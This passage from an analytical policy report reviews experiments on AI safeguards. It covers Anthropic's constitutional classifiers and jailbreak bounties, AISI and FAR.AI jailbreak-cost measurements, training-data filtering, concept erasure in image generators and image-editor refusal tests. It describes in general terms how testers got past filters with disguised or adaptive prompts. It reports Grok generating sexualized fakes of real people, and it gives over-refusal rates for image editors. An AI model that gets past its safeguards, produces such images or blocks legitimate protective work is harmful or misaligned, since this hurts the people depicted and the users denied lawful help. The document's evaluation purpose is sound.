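Suppose the prompt filter stops 980 of 1,000 requests. Testers can't lawfully pass the other 20 to the generator, so the product's failure rate on this test could be anywhere from zero to 2%. An output filter that catches 90% of abusive images would lower the upper limit to 0.2%, but only if it worked equally well on the images those 20 requests would have produced. It might do worse, because images from a new generator can differ from the older material used to test the filter, and a request disguised well enough to pass the prompt filter may produce an image that the output filter also misses.

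Kale and colleagues also warn that test prompts may not resemble what offenders write, and that there is no public benchmark for comparing filters. They want researchers to develop audits that need no images, for example by examining a model's parameters for signs that it can combine the two concepts. Nobody has yet shown that this works for CSAM.

### Donated photographs of adults

Testing for fake nudes of adults is easier because an adult can consent. An auditor can upload their own photograph or a picture of somebody who doesn't exist. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested ten nudification sites with a realistic AI-generated image to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*).

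Testing with a picture of an invented person protects everyone's privacy but leaves a gap in the evidence. The EU's ban covers identifiable people, so a nude of a person who doesn't exist is not a forbidden image. If a site produces one, its operator can still claim that it would have blocked a real stranger's photograph. That may be implausible, but the test can't disprove it. Mantzarlis and Shultz argue that regulators therefore need either full visibility into how these sites process uploaded pictures or a safe harbour for tests with real photographs that people have donated for testing.

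Donated photographs would also allow much larger tests than a few auditors could run with their own faces. A regulator could check whether a service treats women and men differently, or famous and unknown people. It would have to decide beforehand how to score the consent check, since the sites mainly ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. A tester with a donated photograph can tick the box truthfully, but the donor represents someone who never agreed, as in other tests with volunteers. A service should therefore fail if it requires only the tick.

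In the EU and Britain, the donor's consent already removes much of the criminal risk for testers, although they might still want protection from claims that they broke a site's terms of use. They would need a safe harbour more in Minnesota, whose suspended law has no exception for consent or testing. Donors face a different risk, because the operator of a nudification site may keep or publish the picture, and a donor who changes their mind can't get it back.

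These methods cannot be used to test for sexual images of children. Nobody can donate a child's photograph for such a test, and uploading one to see whether the service rejects it would create CSAM whenever the service failed to reject it. Only testers with a legal defence like Britain's could run that check.

### Limits on who may test

Mithani reports fears that offenders would pose as safety workers to generate CSAM under the protection of a safe harbour for testing. Pfefferkorn proposes protecting only a company's employees and people who have a contract with it. Britain's approach is to authorise a small number of organisations in advance. Ministers can attach conditions, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and create fines for testers who break the rules. The fear of impostors is a strong argument against a defence that anybody could invoke after an arrest, but a much weaker one against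 the British scheme, because impostors would first need authorisation from the Home Office.

Authorisation does less to protect testers from harm. Studies have found that viewing abuse material harms content moderators and police officers psychologically, but Kale and colleagues say its effect on red-teamers is still an open question. Software can blur images and automate many of the attacks, but thorough testing still needs people because image generators are especially vulnerable to unusual prompts. AISI is helping to design the British conditions, which are meant to protect researchers' wellbeing, set clear limits on testing and prevent images from leaking.

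One sensible condition would be to limit the number of images. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts. If the true rate were 1%, those attempts would create about 30 illegal images, some of which might resemble real children. A tester who stopped after the first failure would know that the product needed repair. Authorised tests may therefore be better suited to finding faults than to measuring failure rates precisely enough for a legal pass mark.

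The choice of testers also affects how far anyone can trust the results. Pfefferkorn's limit would keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude any academic or charity the provider had not hired, so the provider could choose who examined its product. Under the broader British power, ministers can authorise charities, or even staff in a government department, which could give a regulator results that don't come from the provider.

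## Experiments on safeguards for text generators

The clearest way to test a safeguard is to run the same attacks on the same model with the safeguard on and off. Developers and researchers have done this, or something close to it, for several text generators. Their experiments support two of the steps by which a mandate could reduce harm, with good evidence that tests find real failures and partial evidence that fixes hold. They don't show whether the total amount of harmful text reaching people falls. None of the experiments compares developers under a legal duty with similar developers outside it, so they don't show what a mandate does, including whether it makes companies test more.

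Most of the best experiments also deal with weapons or hacking. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 372 studies of language models and harmful text, found that researchers had concentrated on slurs, stereotypes and other material that is easy to label, and paid less attention to harassment. Evidence from weapons questions may not apply to threatening messages, because a filter can recognize a banned chemical more easily than a threat that depends on who receives it.

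### Anthropic's 2022 study

Anthropic ran an early large comparison. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to behave badly. The team assigned them at random to four kinds of model and didn't tell them which one they had:

- a plain language model;
- a model that had seen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations;
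- a model that drafted sixteen replies, of which workers saw only the two that a scoring program rated least harmful;
- a model trained to earn good marks from that scoring program.

The scoring program was trained on earlier attacks, in which workers chose the more harmful of two replies. The experiment therefore covered the whole cycle that lawmakers now hope for, in which a developer attacks a model, learns from the failures and attacks the improved version.

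The example conversations made no clear difference, even though Anthropic had found them effective in earlier tests with fixed prompts. The model whose worst drafts were discarded was the hardest to attack, but apparently because it often gave evasive answers. Larger versions of the model trained on the scores were harder to attack, across sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. This result is weaker than it looks because it was measured with the same scoring program used to train the model, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Both safer models still gave some harmful answers, and people who reviewed 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

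When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that appeared nowhere in the workers' 38,961 attempts. The workers may have missed these partly because of how they were paid. Most earned a fixed fee for every five conversations, and some reused one template with a few words changed.

Since 2022, developers have begun paying specialists for successful attacks and running automated attacks alongside them. They have also put separate filters around their models, so testers can compare the same model with and without them. Many testers now look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on most of the forbidden questions in a field. A single answer about a toxin may be of little use to a criminal, who would need reliable answers at every stage.

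### The same model with and without filters

Anthropic tested such filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. They used the examples to train one filter for prompts and another for replies. The reply filter checks the text as it is generated and can stop a reply partway through.

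The team then attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with computer-generated prompts seeking information about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the attacks succeeded when the model had only its own refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded once the filters were added.

With the filters, the system refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that could be due to chance. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. These figures are for filters that covered only chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, and people with harmless questions about chemistry got more refusals than other users.

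An earlier prototype shows how much safety a developer can gain by refusing more requests. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one method. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it very hard to sell.

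Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer contributed:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, prompt filter and reply filter | 0.5% |

The rate without safeguards is low because participants often disguised their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model gave no useful answer. Refusal training still has some value despite its small effect here, because these prompts came from people trying to get around it, and most users who ask a harmful question ask it plainly.

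The bounty programme also uncovered a fault in the software surrounding the filters, which a laboratory test of the reply filter alone would have missed. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the team discovered that the software had briefly kept showing text after the reply filter flagged it.

### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. A second method was nearly universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

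The filters made misuse much more laborious but not impossible. The challenge made some things easier for attackers than they would be in real use. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week and says that in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off. But participants spent an average of only about 11 hours each, and a determined group could spend far longer.

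### Repairing the filters and testing them again

Further attacks on these filters exposed two general weaknesses, both related to checking the request and the reply separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the filters with one that reads the request and reply together. It worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a lighter filter in front that passes it only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the lighter filter uses signals from inside the model and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

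Paid testers tried to get each version to answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious failure meant that an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Computing cost of filters (old = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
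|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are the most certain result. If the old filters added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 test, the final version would add less than 1%. It would refuse about 0.05% of ordinary requests. A regulator could therefore give little weight to a large developer's complaint that good filters for this kind of harm are too expensive or too intrusive. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for the older design themselves, so the improvement is smaller than their comparison suggests.

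The evidence that the final version is safer is less certain, because serious failures are rare. At the old failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. But this calculation assumes the attempts were independent, which they weren't. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

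No paid tester found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A safeguard's low failure rate against one group of testers may therefore be a poor predictor of its failure rate against a more skilled group.

Attackers who get past a filter may still get poor answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but fell to 32% and 49% when the team disguised the questions in two of the ways that had worked against the old filters. The gap between the two lower scores worried the team, because somebody might find a disguise that reduces the score less.

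### Old attacks and new ones

Developers can train a safeguard only on attacks they know about or can imagine. Blocking those attacks doesn't always remove the underlying weakness, so attackers may be able to exploit it again with a new disguise. Attackers can also adjust after each failed attempt, while the safeguard usually stays the same until developers update it.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence measured this difference in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). It ran four families of automated attack on two recent Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models blocked almost all attacks that used fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks kept adapting to the model's replies. A developer that tested only with a library of old attacks would have got a misleadingly good result.

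OpenAI has tested whether its fixes work against unfamiliar attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model without its external filters. Half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacking program not used in the model's training. Astra refused most of these prompts, and it also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that could adapt over several messages. On OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

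These results are encouraging, but the true improvement is probably smaller. OpenAI designed the fixed prompts to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. Astra also differs from its predecessor in many ways besides its safety training. The unfamiliar attackers were OpenAI's own. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

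OpenAI also repeats past jailbreaks on each new model. This is useful for catching old faults that return, but it can't show how the model will handle new attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. However, the company warned before the launch that extra safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, so the complete product may still be more restrictive.

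### How much effort an attack takes

AISI measured the 40-fold increase in effort by comparing two leading systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to devise a new method for the later one. Both tests concerned biological weapons, which companies guard against more carefully than almost anything else.

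Other harms get much less protection. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives typical jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, also found open-weight models 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones. AISI reported that some systems answered a few forbidden requests without a jailbreak. The 10-minute figure is probably the better guide for abusive messages or advice on grooming a child, although AISI has not published a separate time for either.

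Safeguards against requests for hacking advice seem to have improved since then. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This was probably the test of GPT-5.5 described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which the team's method worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. Getting answers to biological questions took a similar amount of time in 2025. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that a company can extend strong safeguards to another harm when it decides to.

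AISI tells companies about the problems it finds, and they try to fix them. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. More capable models were not reliably safer, and capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models withstood attacks.

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on models from four companies and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking questions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found one for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58 and one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost above $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, an expert using the same tools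 found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known type that other companies already defend against. This is a strong argument for a minimum standard, since companies with weaker defences could improve a great deal by copying those with stronger ones. It is weaker evidence that a legal duty to test would make them do so, because Google and xAI had both signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the EU's testing duty had applied for almost a year, although the Commission could not yet enforce it.

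### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filters and undo its refusal training with a small amount of retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous facts out of a model's training data to try to create a safeguard that would survive retraining.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. One learned from the full collection. For others, the researchers removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon as well as a medicine. The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list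 had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of this biological knowledge. The team then retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of the kind of text it had removed. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning the material throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards, but it did not change the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

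The team saw no loss of ability outside biology. But it deliberately erred toward removing too much, and some of the discarded documents were harmless science. The models were also small and not meant to compete with commercial ones, so the experiment can't show how much less useful the same filtering would make a leading model for medical research.

The 10,000 steps of retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a well-funded group could retrain a model for much longer. Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation. Adding another safeguard after training helped with this, but O'Brien and colleagues found no combination that withstood their strongest attack.

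AISI, some of whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, has since examined the same approach in open-weight models that work with proteins rather than text. It reported in October 2026 that filtering selectively removed the targeted abilities, but that the effect did not necessarily last when the model was retrained.

Filtering training data will probably work less well against abusive text than against weapons advice. Instructions for handling a virus depend on specialized facts that a developer can leave out, but a threatening message needs little more than ordinary language and some knowledge of the victim, which the user can supply.

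## Experiments on safeguards for image generators

A language model can be useful without most virology knowledge, but an image generator trained without any pictures of people would be useless to most customers. Developers of image generators therefore try to remove much narrower abilities, or leave the model unchanged and check requests and outputs. In experiments so far, checks on the provider's own servers have stopped most forbidden images. Safeguards inside the model have been much less effective, but they are the only ones that remain after someone downloads it.

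### Filtering the training data

Developers trained many early open-weight generators on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. Its compilers used hash matching and keyword searches to remove CSAM, but in December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in it. The compilers had also scored each image for how likely it was to be sexual. Stability AI excluded high-scoring images when it trained Stable Diffusion 2, but other researchers still generated sexual images with that model.

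*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tests how well it works to filter pictures of children out of training data, as Thorn advises for any training set that contains adult sexual content. Elissa Redmiles described the study's early results.

The team first compared more than 20 automated methods for finding children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children, but also flagged 35% of those without children. In a collection of 2.3 million images, it discarded 27.2% but still left at least 9,800 pictures of children. In a second collection, of 34.3 million images, it found only 87.3% of the pictures of children and left about 519,000.

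The researchers then trained generators from scratch on each collection, with and without the filter. They prompted the generators for images of a child wearing glasses, their lawful stand-in for CSAM, and had people judge the results. They measured difficulty as the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The filter reduced the success rate, but the model trained on the smaller collection still needed only 12 attempts, so more than one attempt in five succeeded. The model trained on the larger collection needed nine. With automated help choosing prompts, the numbers fell to nine and seven. Commercial training sets are far larger, so the same filter would leave more pictures of children in them and probably protect less.

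The filter did more to change the children's apparent age, which people judged to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight without it. That might prevent some of the worst material, but a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Brief retraining on ordinary pictures of children removed most of this protection. One filtered model then needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The apparent ages fell to about 11 and 10. The filter also made no measurable difference when the team adapted the models to depict a particular child, which is how offenders make new images of a known victim.

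Even a perfect filter on the training data would not have prevented a model from being retrained to produce the filtered content. To simulate such a filter, researchers tested a version of Stable Diffusion with a Pokémon character that appeared only after the model's release. No prompt produced the character. After they retrained the model on 200 pictures of it, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

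Because glasses are a stand-in, the attempt counts don't carry over to CSAM. The finding about retraining is more likely to hold, because it concerns how easily a model can learn a missing subject. It contrasts with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered text models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining. This is probably because a model needs far more material to learn a specialized field of biology than to learn what a child looks like.

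Filtering also had side effects. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds. According to CISPA, the German research centre where Creţu works, a request for a "mother" often produced a woman with a baby before filtering. Afterwards, the babies disappeared and the women looked noticeably older. An earlier team that removed every picture of a person from its training data could not get its model to draw people at all. This approach prevents CSAM, but it also prevents most of the images customers want.

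The computing time required is a weak excuse for a large company not to filter its images. Filtering the 34.3 million images took eight high-end chips nine days. At that speed, a company with 1,000 such chips could filter two billion images in less than a week.

### Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability from a trained model. Most of these methods adjust the model's parameters until a prompt for a concept produces something else. *VisualErase* (2026) used 109 pairs of pictures, each showing the same person nude and clothed in the same pose and setting, to teach the model to produce the clothed version.

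Tests of these methods usually count how much nudity remains and check whether other pictures have become worse. *Semantic Surgery* (2025), for example, used 4,703 public prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and counted how many results a nudity detector flagged. It also tested removing up to 100 celebrities at once. Removing a celebrity could stop people from getting a fake by typing a famous name, but it doesn't help a private person whose photograph somebody uploads.

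Nudity has proved unusually hard to remove. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) attributes this to the many related ways a prompt can express it. A model that no longer responds to one word may still respond to another. *AEGIS* (2026) also reports that existing methods struggle with nudity, and *Bi-Erasing* (2025) finds that many of them preserve picture quality but remove the unwanted content only weakly.

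According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), some methods that withstand attacks make unrelated pictures much worse and need a lot of computing power, while methods that need less often fail under attack. Each of these papers proposes a new method, so the researchers had some reason to stress the faults of older ones. But several teams have reported the same weaknesses, and a developer that relied on concept removal alone would be taking a considerable risk.

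The results also depend on which detector is used to identify nudity. *VisualErase* reports that NudeNet, which most of these studies use, frequently flags censored or non-explicit pictures as nudity, and replaces it with a model that looks for recognizable explicit nudity. Studies that rely on NudeNet may therefore overstate how often removal fails. Worse, a developer who tunes an image generator until NudeNet flags nothing may also stop it from producing swimwear and other lawful pictures.

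Much of this research still uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *Z-Erase* (2026) extends concept removal to a newer kind of generator, but in its test of sexual content, an older method left less nudity than Z-Erase did.

### Checking the prompt and the picture

When Javier Rando and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion's output filter in 2022, they found that it screened for sexual content but not for violence or gore. They had to work this out themselves because the developers had documented so little. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the German research group that helped develop the generator, has "More information needed" under many headings.

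Providers now publish more. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives separate results for the prompt filter and for the model that checks pictures. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to elicit forbidden pictures, had another model judge each result ten times, and took the consensus. It then counted how many of the forbidden pictures each safeguard would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough failures.

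| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in the test | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures produced | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% (27) | 12.5% (58) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The picture check was the stronger safeguard in both modes, but in standard mode the prompt filter caught 60 forbidden pictures that the picture check missed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, about 2.9% of the forbidden pictures would have got past both. The actual figure was 3.9%, so the two safeguards missed the same pictures slightly more often than chance would predict.

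Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures than standard mode because OpenAI had trained it to respond to harmful requests with harmless pictures. The safeguards missed a larger share of the forbidden pictures it did produce, so the two modes ended up about equally safe. A regulator that looked only at the filters' detection rates would have rated thinking mode much less safe than standard mode.

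Press reports in late November 2026 quoted bypass rates of roughly 3% to 13% for leading image models. Those figures may come from OpenAI's miss rates of 3.9% and 12.5%, but the link is unconfirmed. If so, they describe two modes of one company's product. The miss rate is the share of forbidden pictures that got through after the model had already produced them, so 12.5% doesn't mean that one adversarial attempt in eight succeeds. Of all the attempts in OpenAI's test, about one in 115 succeeded in standard mode and one in 120 in thinking mode.

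The design is sound for comparing safeguards because it measures both on the same pictures. It is less useful for measuring overall safety because OpenAI wrote the prompts, supplied the judge and did not report how many harmless pictures the filters would have blocked. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again in September as a baseline for its successor, 1.64% of prompts led to an unsafe picture, nearly twice the April figure.

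In the September results, the main Images 2.5 model let through an unsafe picture for 2.86% of prompts about wrongdoing, 1.69% of those about abuse and 0.52% of sexual prompts.

Outside testers have found much higher failure rates. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Under advanced attacks, Nano Banana Pro had a worst-case safe rate of 54% and Seedream about 20%, according to the project's website, *A Safety Report*. Seedream refused more requests but its failures were more extreme, so comparing the two by refusals alone would have favoured the more dangerous product.

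Part of the gap between internal and external results comes from different definitions of harm. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator illustrated false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80% of cases. In OpenAI's September test, only 0.35% of political prompts led to an unsafe picture. A picture can probably spread a false claim without breaking the rules OpenAI's judge applies.

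Newer products are not reliably safer. In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle repeated a test from that spring in which six generators were asked for fake election images. They found real improvement at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (Kern, 2026) reported that researchers had bypassed OpenAI's and Google's filters and that newer models might be even more prone to producing forbidden nudes.

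### Editing photographs of real people

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested whether image editors judge an uploaded picture and the user's instruction together. They paired each of 660 pictures, half harmless and half unsafe, with the same nine instructions. The pictures came from 11 categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content. Three of the instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three were protective, such as blurring sensitive details; and three were harmful, such as adding unsafe elements.

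The researchers sent all 5,940 combinations to a Google model, an OpenAI model and two versions of Qwen, an open-weight editor from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version ran on Alibaba's servers, and they ran the other themselves.

| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits of unsafe pictures blocked | Harmless or protective edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
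| OpenAI GPT Image | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, hosted by Alibaba | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, downloaded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the Google and OpenAI systems allowed an edit depended far more on the instruction than on the picture. When the instruction was harmful, Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to harmless pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones. Sexual pictures were the main exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to harmless pictures in the sexual category but 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers have had more than a decade to improve nudity detectors.

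The team used general harmful instructions that could apply to any picture, and recorded whether a system returned an edited picture, not whether that picture was harmful. These percentages are therefore not failure rates for nudification. The Google and OpenAI models were also small or older versions. The experiment still supports OpenAI's more recent decision to have one model examine the photograph and the instruction together.

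Even a strong nudity filter lets through much degrading material. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by The Guardian in which several chatbots removed religious head coverings from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined 50,000 public conversations on X in which Grok had generated an image. In about 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualized fake of a real person and Grok complied. Many of these cases went beyond direct requests for nudity and developed over a series of edits, so a provider has to judge the whole conversation as well as each request.

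A fix to an image-editing tool can also leave other ways to make the same harmful images. According to bdnews24 (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a fault that let people make fake nudes of real people with ChatGPT, but the researchers who had reported the fault told the BBC that another method still worked.

### Lawful pictures that filters block

Some of the harmless edits that Yang and colleagues requested would have made an unsafe picture safer. Gemini and GPT Image each refused about one in five of these protective edits. Such refusals prevent no harm, and a moderator could encounter one when trying to blur an injury before showing a photograph to colleagues.

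When the pictures were harmless, Gemini blocked about 10.9% of neutral and protective edits, and GPT Image about 7.0%. These pictures came from the same categories as the unsafe ones, so many had themes that resembled forbidden material. On 200 everyday photographs from another collection, the rates fell to 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT Image. Over-refusal therefore mainly affects people who work with sensitive subjects, and a test that uses only everyday pictures will detect little of it.

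The published results give a rough minimum for how often GPT Image blocked harmless edits to harmless pictures in the sexual category. Six of the nine instructions were harmless, so an ideal system would have allowed 66.7% of the edits to these pictures. GPT Image allowed 60.4%, so it must have blocked at least 9% of the harmless edits, and more if it allowed any harmful ones. A lingerie seller describes the same problem in *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a Google forum complaint that the generator had suddenly begun to reject ordinary product pictures. One complaint can't show how common this is.

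The 11 categories in this test come from an old OpenAI policy that treated pictures of disease, diagnosis and treatment as a risk. A picture from a hospital ward could therefore count as unsafe, and a system that refused to brighten it would get a better safety score. None of these experiments gives separate rates for medical pictures, art or lawful nudity, so the over-blocking that would matter most to doctors, museums and adults who consent to explicit pictures remains largely unmeasured.

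### What survives a download

The two versions of Qwen show that protection can depend heavily on where a model runs. Alibaba's hosted service blocked 61.9% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures. The downloaded model, which has the same basic abilities, carried out every edit the researchers requested. The hosted service's filters were lax in most other categories, but they were the only safeguard either version had in this test.

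| Safeguard | After download | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Remains | Mostly lost |
| Concept removal | Remains | Probably lost |
| Prompt filter | User can switch it off | User can switch it off |
| Output classifier | User can switch it off | User can switch it off |
| Account monitoring | Gone | Gone |

The entry for retraining after concept removal is an inference from the Pokémon experiment. If retraining can add a character that was absent from a model's original training data, restoring a removed concept should be no harder.

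This makes open-weight image models the hardest case for a law on safeguards. Some critics of strict liability fear that it would end open release. If developers were liable for whatever anyone did with an altered copy, a university or small company might well stop publishing models, while the largest providers could keep offering closed models with their own filters. Safety research would suffer too. Researchers tested concept removal on open-weight models because they could change the parameters, which outsiders can't do with a closed product.

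Supporters of liability reply that people build dedicated abuse tools on these same models. Somebody starting a nudification service can use a capable generator for free and leave out every filter. The original developer decides what goes into the training data and can't undo that decision after release. If the law excuses developers because they can't control copies, it rewards them for giving up control.

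The experiments support holding developers liable for failing to take precautions available before release. Large developers can afford to filter training data, which makes misuse somewhat harder for people who only write prompts. Developers can also test a model and withhold it if the results are bad. No known safeguard reliably survives retraining, so a law requiring one would effectively ban the release of any capable image model. The EU's rules take an intermediate approach, in which a provider's duty to correct misuse depends on how it released the system.

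Neither side has good evidence about how many developers would stop releasing models, or how much abuse that would prevent. The benefit would be limited at first because the old models remain available. Creţu and colleagues chose to test a design from 2022 partly because offenders still favour it. New rules can't recall existing copies of old models, but they can apply to the companies that host them and to anyone who turns them into a service.

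## How companies carry out red-teaming in practice

Most experiments on safeguards involved people who wanted to find failures and had time to look, but a company testing its own product before launch has a deadline, a budget and a reason to hope that testers find little. Interviews, published documents and a few decisions that became public give some idea of how much companies test and what they do with the results.

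### What companies publish about their tests

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their most powerful new models, using their own staff and outsiders. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises were voluntary and carried no penalties. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises.

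The team turned eight commitments, including red-teaming, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, compared with 53% across all indicators. Seven documented internal red-teaming and eight documented external red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests covering every risk named in the commitment. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators. About a third of the companies reported on adversarial testing they had used to decide whether a model was fit to deploy.

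Even a full score for red-teaming is little evidence about sexual images, because the red-teaming commitment lists weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. A separate, much vaguer commitment covers protecting children. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for that commitment because the company works with Thorn and NCMEC, but they also noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

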